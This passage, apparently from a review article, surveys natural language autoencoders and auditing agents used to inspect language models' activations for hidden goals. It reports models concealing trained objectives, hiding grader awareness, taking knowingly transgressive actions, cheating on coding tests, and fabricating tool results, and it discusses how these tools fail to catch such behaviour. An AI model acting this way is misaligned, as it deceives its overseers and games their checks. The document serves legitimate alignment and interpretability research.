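Bazzani and Mossing write that developers now commonly use NLAs in pre-release audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, researchers used them to look for cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its response mentioned. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that awareness of tests and graders was significant and not always put into words. Its summary also states that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions while aware that they are transgressive. The summary attributes this finding to "interpretability analyses" without specifying how much NLAs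 contributed.

In all of these examples, Anthropic audited its own models with its own tool. The examples show that NLAs gave its researchers useful leads, but not how many other leads proved useless.

Auditors often want to know whether a particular part of the prompt caused a model's mistake. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA's description could help answer this. They gave Qwen3-8B a prompt with 30 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were marked by a black square, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. They also asked the last question without the square to check whether the square had caused Qwen's mistake. A language model then tried to determine this from the NLA's description. Neither training the NLA for longer nor improving its design made the language model better at this.

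One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several tools, including NLAs, were no better than a baseline that used only the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### What it costs

A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, although transcripts in real audits are often longer. Auditors therefore have to choose which passages to examine, and may choose the wrong ones. SAE features and probes take much less compute, so they are better suited to scanning large amounts of text. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used unusually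 strong SAE features to choose which training transcripts to examine more closely.

Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The largest commercial models would need far more compute.

People who can't afford to train their own NLAs can use ones that Anthropic has already trained. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a free service on Neuronpedia, a website for studying the internals of models. The service covers Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by default it allows each user 120 requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each. At that rate, processing a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours.

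Lin and Chanin also gave the verbalizer directions from an SAE instead of activations, and found that it wrote passable labels for some features. This could take much less compute than having a large language model study the texts that activate each feature. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why it sometimes works.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. With 64 tokens in each group, a 10,000-token transcript would need 157 descriptions instead of 10,000. But averaging can hide a signal that appears at only one token, since that token contributes only 1/64 of the result. In the Taboo models' replies, signs of the secret word were concentrated at the start, and larger groups made the NLA less likely to find the word.

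Averaging helped when the signal covered a longer passage. In another experiment, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool and made up the result without telling the user. Signs of fabrication appeared throughout the made-up passage. Larger groups made these signs easier to find until the groups began to include text from outside the passage. The best group size therefore depends on what the auditor is looking for, which the auditor may not know. Training an NLA on groups of different sizes reduced the loss of accuracy with large groups.

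### Related designs

Chalnev independently developed a very similar system at about the same time, using a warm start followed by reinforcement learning on the reconstruction error. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev concluded that this result mostly confirmed "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good." Linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

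A verbalizer can also be a starting point for training an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers for Opus 4.6 to answer questions, using the LatentQA data. The resulting oracles did better than one trained on the questions alone. But a simpler first stage, in which the model learned to reproduce the words before an activation, often worked about as well and took less compute. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%.

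Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, adapted the method to compare a model before and after further training. If that training gave the model a hidden habit, the difference between its old and new activations might reveal it. They run the same text through both versions and calculate

difference = activation after training − activation before training

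They then have the verbalizer describe the result. An ordinary NLA isn't trained on differences of this kind, so they first tested whether it could describe the results of arithmetic on activations. For example, they subtracted the activation for "man" from the activation for "king" and added the activation for "woman". The NLA's description should then mention "queen". Across four models and thousands of such combinations, the expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of descriptions at the most informative position. The subtracted word almost never appeared.

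They next applied the NLAs to the Taboo models. For most of the secret words, at least some descriptions of the differences included the word. The best positions were often before the user's message, so an auditor wouldn't need to find a question that made the model reveal anything. Some successes were misleading, however. The NLA mentioned "book" for nearly all the Taboo models, so mentioning it for the model whose secret was "book" is only weak evidence that the NLA detected the secret.

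Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the NLA further on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. On Taboo models it hadn't seen in this training, the average rate of naming the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The rate for other models' secret words mostly stayed below 2%, so the NLA hadn't just learned to list likely candidates. For Gemma-3-12B, the increase was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%. The bonus also requires known answers, which NLAs were meant to work without.

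A harder test used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that earlier researchers had trained on a narrow kind of harmful advice. A language model used the output of one method at a time to try to work out what the training was about, and received a grade from 1 to 5. One method, the activation difference lens, combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. The last column gives the language model's grades when it could only question the versions before and after training.

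| Training subject | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA beat questioning alone but had the lowest average of the three methods that read the model's internals. Its descriptions usually began with a genre, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing. The language model reading them often mistook the genre for the main finding. The descriptions probably followed this pattern because the verbalizer learned to imitate summaries of ordinary web text during the warm start.

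Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested how well an NLA works on later versions of its target without retraining. For the Taboo versions of Qwen2.5-7B, reconstruction was slightly better than for the original. For the Taboo versions of Llama-3.3-70B, the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code, the original NLA was no longer usable. A developer can therefore keep the same NLA after light changes to a model, but would need a new one after extensive training.

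## Why a description can reconstruct an activation and still be false

An NLA's verbalizer learns to write descriptions that a reconstructor can use to rebuild an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can make this reconstruction possible without being true. The description has to contain enough information to identify the activation, but it doesn't have to be right about what the activation does in the model.

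Their example is a description with two parts: the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and the second characterises it. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, an engineer could delete the second and get the same score. She could also replace the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would then change only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the claim was true.

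The same problem arises in the Lyon example, where both models compute "France" but only model A uses it to answer "Paris". The description "the model has identified the country as France and is using this to find the capital" is true of model A and false of model B. If the two activations are alike, the description reconstructs both equally well.

### How a false detail can raise the score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a text about Korean historical records. According to one description, the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty. The text never mentioned them, but the title is so closely tied to the subject that it could still help the reconstructor recover the activation.

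Suppose the activation is (1, 0). From "Korean historical records" alone, the reconstructor might produce (0.8, 0.3), and with the false title added it might produce (0.9, 0.2). The numbers are invented, but they show what happens to the squared error:

without the title: 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13
with the title: 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05

Training would then make the description with the false title more likely.

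Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested what the reconstructor relies on by deleting one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. But among false claims, deleting one related to the text raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the subject, and that true claims do best because they are usually the closest. Both trends were noisy, and every claim in the test was about the text rather than what the model was doing with it.

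Results from Chalnev's similar system had already suggested that a description can identify an activation without describing it well. The system's descriptions nearly always picked out the right activation, but they were worse than linear probes at classifying it.

A draft paper, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measures the gap between reconstructing an activation and describing it correctly, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each of several competing descriptions, and the description whose reconstruction is closest to the real activation wins. The NLA's description of a conversation beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then changed a single claim in each description, for example by replacing trademark compliance with copyright compliance. The originals beat these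 altered versions only 60.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing.

The false edits increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by 0.06 degrees on average, compared with 1.78 degrees for light rewording that kept every claim intact.

This test assumes that the NLA's own description is the true one, which is doubtful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that 92.6% of the checkable claims from a released NLA for the same model were not supported by the text. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would make a result near 50% unsurprising. The perfect score against other conversations is more informative, because it shows that descriptions with so many errors can still identify their activations.

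A good reconstruction may not require a description. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It explained 64% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 80% for one of their NLAs. An NLA could therefore get much of the available reward by copying out a few words, so text inversion remains a risk.

Lek and colleagues describe a study in which Zhang and Turner initialised NLAs in different ways. The NLAs reconstructed activations about equally well, but their explanations differed in plausibility. An auditor who looked only at the reconstruction score would have no reason to prefer one explanation to another. Zhang and Turner also found that the claims of normally initialised NLAs became less plausible during training. Implausible claims aren't always false, but this decline would be surprising if better reconstruction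 made descriptions more accurate.

### How many of the claims are false

To estimate how often NLAs make false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each description and compared them with the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and it stayed roughly flat during training. This was disappointing because the deletion test had suggested that training should gradually remove false claims.

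Broad themes, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records", were right more often than named people or supposed quotations. The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that true claims made at the final token had appeared at earlier tokens more often than false ones. Repetition is only a rough guide, though, since a verbalizer can repeat the same mistake, like the NLA that mentioned "book" for nearly all the Taboo models.

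Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. It marked a claim as supported if the text stated or implied it, contradicted if the text ruled it out, and unsupported otherwise. Their main measure is

assertion risk = (unsupported + contradicted claims) ÷ all claims checked

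A separate test measured whether the descriptions were useful. The judge saw only the description and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options.

| Target model | Assertion risk | Right continuation chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

One source text gave Jonn Hart as a singer's stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as his real name. An NLA for Qwen gave his "actual" name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as Scott Gellell, and then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. The NLA correctly identified that the text was about somebody's real name, which would be enough to choose the correct continuation, but it got the name wrong all three times.

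One likely reason a description gets details wrong is that the activation doesn't contain them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that a probe recovered specific facts from Qwen2.5-7B's activations about three times less accurately than the general subject. A verbalizer that has learned to write specific summaries will presumably guess the missing details.

Dingeto also replaced 1,517 specific claims in an NLA's descriptions with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share of claims that affect the reconstruction is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a certain topic, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time.

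Lek and colleagues then trained NLAs for three open models with the original method, and found that the problem got worse as reconstruction improved. Their index of the problem had a correlation with reconstruction quality of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. However, the index combines assertion risk with writing defects such as repetition and contradictions. Any two quantities that rise during training will also be correlated, so these figures don't prove that better reconstruction causes false claims.

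The finding that the problem grew seems to conflict with the flat rate in the original paper, but the difference may be small. In the new training runs, assertion risk rose by at most 11 percentage points and ended at about 80%, so most of the unsupported claims must already have been there after the warm start, when the verbalizer had only learned to imitate summaries.

The studies also used different target models, texts and judges. Opus 4.6 is presumably much larger than the models in the new runs, and among the released NLAs, the two for the largest models had the lowest rates. The warm-start summaries came from Claude Opus 4.5 in one study and from a small Qwen model in the other. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

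Assertion risk can also count a real insight as an error. When the NLA for Opus 4.6 described a user as a Russian speaker, nothing in the English text supported the claim. A judge comparing the claim with the text would probably have marked it as unsupported, although it helped the researchers find the faulty training data. The measure doesn't distinguish insights like this from fabrications such as invented surnames.

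### Claims about what the model was thinking

Anyone with the source text can check a claim that it mentions a dynasty, but claims that the model suspected a test or intended to mislead a grader are much harder to check. Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation from their measure, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their own results apply only to claims about the text. The error rates therefore don't cover the claims auditors care about most.

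Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for claims that can't be checked, though they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the two rates are related. A broad claim such as "the model suspects a test" might be more reliable than a detail such as a surname, since the verbalizer gets themes right more often than details. It might also be less reliable, because the warm start gave the verbalizer only another model's guesses about what the target was thinking.

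Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses and testing them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that other methods are often unavailable where they are needed most, as with hidden goals and deliberate deception. Researchers can check a description of a model organism against what they deliberately trained into it, but they have no such reference for an ordinary commercial model.

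A successful steering test can still leave open what an activation represents. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, the resulting vector made Opus choose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice but argue that it could have represented a belief about the reward, the task's instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. The same edit might change the answer in all three cases.

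An engineer could routinely test a description by changing the part that characterises the activation and checking whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score offers no support for that part, and she should mark it as unverified. If it does, she can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Reports would also list identifying and characterising claims separately. These would be easy improvements, but the test requires a prediction specific enough to fail, and a claim that a model "feels uneasy" may not provide one.

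Math problems are a more controlled way to study hidden reasoning. Hu and Greenblatt tested whether NLA descriptions reveal how a model reaches an answer when it writes no steps. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on 4,913 problems. They made Qwen3-8B answer immediately and used the NLA to describe its activation just before the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the description mentioned a method that Qwen could plausibly have used, such as Vieta's formula.

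A plausible method may not be the one the model used. Haiku's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would have passed this test, although attribution graphs showed that it used a different method. The judge also saw the problem, so a verbalizer could score well by recognising the type of problem and guessing the usual method.

### What squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also found a flaw in the reward itself, which may not increase when a description adds true information. Their example has four equally likely activations, which point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The reconstructor must output a single vector of length 1, and its loss is the average squared distance from the real activation.

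Suppose the description is "horizontal", which rules out up and down. If the reconstructor's guess points right, the squared distance is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. If the guess points up, the squared distance is 2 in both cases, so the average is the same, and no other guess gives a lower one.

Without any description, guessing right gives squared distances of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The description has halved the number of possibilities but earned nothing. By contrast, "right or up" also leaves two possibilities, but the reconstructor can now guess a point between them, about (0.71, 0.71), and reduce the loss to 0.59. The general rule is

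lowest possible loss = 2 − 2 × length of the average activation that fits the description

Right and left cancel out, so their average has length zero. The reward depends only on this average, not on anything else the description reveals about which activations are possible.

The proposed replacement, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

noisy copy = a × activation + b × random noise, where a² + b² = 1

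The reconstructor has to work out what the noise was, which is equivalent to recovering the activation. Suppose the activation points right, but the noisy copy, after dividing by a, is (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to up as to right. If b is 0.6a, the best estimate without a description is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate moves to about (0.91, 0). The error falls to 0.01, and the description now receives a reward for the information it provides.

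The noise level matters. With almost no noise, the copy gives the activation away and the description is useless. With almost nothing but noise, the reconstructor can only estimate the average again. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of levels:

reward = −½ × (squared error in estimating the noise, added up over the noise levels)

In the example with four directions, this gives "horizontal" an average advantage of about 0.69 over an empty description. That is the natural logarithm of 2, the standard measure of the information gained by halving the possibilities.

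Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on the same three models. The last two columns show how often a judge could use the description to answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense.

| Target model | Assertion risk, original method | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Questions right, original method | Questions right, Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
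| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful on these questions and had fewer writing defects. Another test was to predict whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. On that test, Flow-NLA did slightly better for Gemma but worse for the other two models.

But most of the checkable claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't measure whether a claim is true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still favour unsupported wording. The example with four directions shows why the old reward misses some information, but not why the new one should lead to fewer false claims. The evidence for that comes from the experiment, which relied on an automated judge and covered three fairly small models.

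### Testing for a private code

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, they could develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might learn to write "autumn" whenever the text contained computer code, and the reconstructor might learn to interpret "autumn" that way. The description would look like English, but a person would misunderstand it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. If the pair relied on peculiar wording, a rewrite should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the description, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French each made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect didn't grow during training. Cutting the description to two or three sentences had a larger effect, but a summary also removes ordinary information.

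The draft on monitorability found much the same for the released Qwen NLA. Having another model paraphrase a description typically moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as replacing the description with one of a different conversation. Shuffling all the words moved it 15.2% as far, but people rely on word order too, so this isn't evidence of a code. However, about one paraphrase in 20 moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

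These tests can miss a code that consists of false claims instead of odd wording. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories made by filling in a template, so the correct description of each activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims. For example, the verbalizer might say that every story about a baker is set in Rome, even when it isn't. A careful paraphrase or a French translation would keep the word "Rome", so the code would still work.

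Dingeto exposed these codes by testing the descriptions on a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's output. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the first reconstructor depended on 53% to 89% of the claims, while the second depended on only 8% to 23%. Both depended on the true claims, so the second wasn't simply worse at reconstruction.

The stories are far simpler than real text, but a similar pattern appeared in an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words that the verbalizer claimed were in the text, but only 6% of the claimed words were there. These results don't show that large NLAs have the same problem, but the rewriting tests don't rule it out, and the deletion test had already shown that related false claims help the reconstructor.

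### Rewarding accurate claims

An obvious remedy is to reward the verbalizer for telling the truth. Bazzani and Mossing added such a reward at the end of training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the preceding text and with four continuations written by the target model, then graded its accuracy from 1 to 9. The new reward was

reward = reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (grade − 5) ÷ 4

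A grade of 9 adds 0.0213 to the score, and a grade of 1 subtracts the same amount. A description full of made-up claims can therefore still outscore an accurate one if its squared error is lower by more than about 0.043.

After 50 extra training steps, a substantially larger share of the checkable claims was accurate. The main drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had added to the target's activations. Its other scores did not decline meaningfully.

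When Bazzani and Mossing used an accuracy reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to produce vague descriptions. One source text was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA's description placed the event at both Berkeley and Loyola in Chicago. The description from the NLA trained with the accuracy reward was of an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is correct but gives an auditor very little information. The short final stage made the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

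The grader had instructions to ignore claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. A verbalizer could therefore become more accurate about universities but not about deception. Lek and colleagues also worry that training on the source text could make descriptions worse at conveying what only the activation reveals. In the extreme case, an NLA could earn a high accuracy grade by repeating the text.

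Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer more activations to read. The ordinary NLA reads one layer, but for six of the Taboo models it found the secret word more reliably when given an earlier layer than its usual one. They therefore gave a new version 28 layers at once, and it did better on these models. Adding a weighted mixture of activations from earlier in the text helped it identify the period in which a book was written. The full set of changes, including the accuracy reward, improved most scores but didn't help with guessing a blogger's age, perhaps because the activations contain little information about it.

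Longer training isn't a general solution because the descriptions became worse at conveying mathematical methods and book periods, even as they kept getting better at revealing secret words and added concepts for most of the training. An auditor may miss a secret by stopping early or lose information about the model's reasoning by training longer. Bazzani and Mossing therefore recommend testing NLAs on a wide range of tasks instead of relying on the reconstruction score.

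### Training the target model to be decodable

Dingeto proposes changing the target model so that its activations are easier to read. Researchers first choose the information they want to keep readable, such as whether certain words appear in the recent text. While the target model trains, they attach small linear classifiers to one of its layers and train everything together:

loss = next-token loss + w × classifiers' loss

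The number w sets how much the classifiers matter. The second term pushes the model to store the chosen information in a form that a simple probe can read. The researchers then train new probes to check that the method worked, because the original classifiers could have adapted to quirks of the model.

Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M with 64 chosen words. New probes could tell whether a word was present with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for an ordinary model without the extra training. The next-token loss rose by 0.010, which was too little to distinguish from zero. A new verbalizer was also more accurate. In its output, 44% of the words it listed as present were in the text, compared with 6% for the ordinary model, though it still left out most of the words that were present.

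The probe is therefore more useful than the verbalizer as a check. In one test, a program replaced true words in descriptions with false ones, choosing those that least reduced the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty for false words. A probe on the specially trained model still distinguished true from false claims with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

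The method protects only the information that researchers choose in advance. For other words, the probe did no better on the specially trained model than on the ordinary one. With 512 chosen words, the increase in next-token loss grew to between 0.14 and 0.20. The benefit disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training unless the researchers kept the classifiers, so a developer would have to maintain them through every later stage of training.

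An auditor could also have checked these words by reading the text. To protect information about a hidden goal, developers would need training examples labelled with the model's real goals, which the auditor is still trying to discover. Even information that can be read from an activation may have no effect on the model's answers. When Dingeto replaced the activations that contained the chosen words, the model's behaviour barely changed.

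## AI agents that investigate a model and report to people

A person using any of the tools described so far has to choose the prompts, pick the tokens to examine, interpret the output and think of a way to test that interpretation. Since 2024, researchers have handed more of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can run other software and act on the results. People then read the agent's report instead of the tools' output.

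Rott Shaham and colleagues built an early example, MAIA, in 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that an agent can design its own experiments and use the results to refine its hypotheses. Earlier automated systems, such as those that label neurons, followed a procedure people had set in advance.

### How an agent investigates

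Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that studies one small part of a model at a time, usually an attention head. An attention step contains several heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. In one task, the target model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the agent has to work out what a particular head contributes.

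The agent starts with logit-lens readings for ten such prompts and a record of which words the head attends to. It then repeats three steps:

1. It analyses the latest results.
2. It writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses the next experiments and gives a reason for each.

In one kind of experiment, the agent copies the head's output from one prompt into the model's run on another to see whether the answer changes. The agent can also write new prompts. For example, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to find out whether a head responds only to giving. The agent decides when to stop, then submits a short description of the head with the main evidence. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

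Agents can also investigate a whole model. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such agents. The first talks to the target model, analyses data and uses interpretability tools to look for hidden goals. The second builds tests for a given behaviour, and Anthropic judged that 88% of its tests measured the intended behaviour. The third holds hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel. It found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, and Anthropic used it in assessing Claude 4.

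### Why the recipe contains chocolate

The investigator's best-known case is the chocolate-recommending model organism that Marks and colleagues described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The version in the later experiments is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, like the one for chocolate, but others are not, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

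An auditor who notices the chocolate has found only a symptom of the root cause, which is that the model knows about these supposed biases and exploits them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three out of four human teams detected the hidden objective. Researchers can repeat the exercise with a fresh agent as often as they like, but people can't repeat it once they know the answer.

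Bricken and colleagues therefore gave the case to Anthropic's investigator. It succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The successful SAE may have helped mainly by finding incriminating text.

To rule this out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text without those documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a new auditing agent because it didn't know about the published audit. In a typical successful run without access to the training data, the agent asks for a recipe and gets one with chocolate. It then has the NLA describe the activations across the response. Some descriptions, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, call the behaviour a case of "known reward model biases" or something similar. The agent connects this with the chocolate and names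 the root cause in its report.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. The agent's success depended on which training data it could search:

| Data the agent could search | Without an SAE or NLA | Effect of adding the SAE | Effect of adding the NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No reliable success | No reliable gain | Agent could find the root cause |
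| Pretraining text only | Did well | No reliable gain | No gain |
| All training data | Did worse than with pretraining text only | No reliable gain | Higher success rate |

The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. When the agent could search only the pretraining text, it often entered "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. It was less successful when it could also search the data from later training, because it mostly looked there, apparently assuming that misbehaviour starts at that stage.

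A developer auditing its own model has the training data, so a plain text search is the baseline that other methods need to beat. The search worked so well here because someone had written training documents that describe the problem by name. A model could instead learn a bad behavior from thousands of examples that never mention it, and the agent would then have no obvious phrase to search for.

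The NLA's result also has weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier work had already located the reward-model biases. NLAs trained at a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also started as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford paper. That is fair in this audit, since the knowledge came from the model under investigation, but a description may not reflect what was in the particular activation. The researchers had also added a clause to the grading rules that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the older rules undervalued. They tuned the grader on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then left it unchanged.

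The bias features played only a small part in the soup recommendation that Lindsey and colleagues traced, so the agent's winning report would correctly describe the model's training but overstate its role in that answer. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agent found.

### Which tools help an agent find a planted behaviour

Results from one model organism may not apply to others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, giving 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The stricter method, KTO, used the model's earlier confessions as examples of what not to write.

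The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and had one extra tool in most configurations. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Each configuration had 16 runs on each model.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
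| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the target's internals. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant. It can also write the next message as the user, which may reveal what kinds of conversation it saw in training. Prefilling means writing the first words of the target's answer and letting it continue. None of these techniques helped when the agent had to use them unaided (success rates were 34.5% to 35.0%), but they did help when a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the results together.

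The five tools that read or change a model's internals helped most on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the KTO models, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. No tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points on KTO models that had learned from example conversations.

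These tools sometimes made a large difference. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with the improved version of prefilling, which is much simpler.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other cases, the tool distracted the agent from a better approach. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a behaviour about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

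The agent also failed to draw conclusions from relevant evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the tools better.

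A 58% success rate also overstates how useful the reports would be, because nine of the ten guesses could be wrong and somebody would still have to find out which one was right.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent audit five models together. The pair identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide anything, which makes auditing easier.

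### Whether internals add anything to the transcript

Tests with planted behaviours may favour tools that read activations. For example, a secret word stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, so the challenge is to tell which part mattered.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on mistakes of this kind. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. Their system, CHIVE, takes tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. An investigating agent looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge then checks whether the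 experiments support the agent's explanation. One investigation costs about $1.90.

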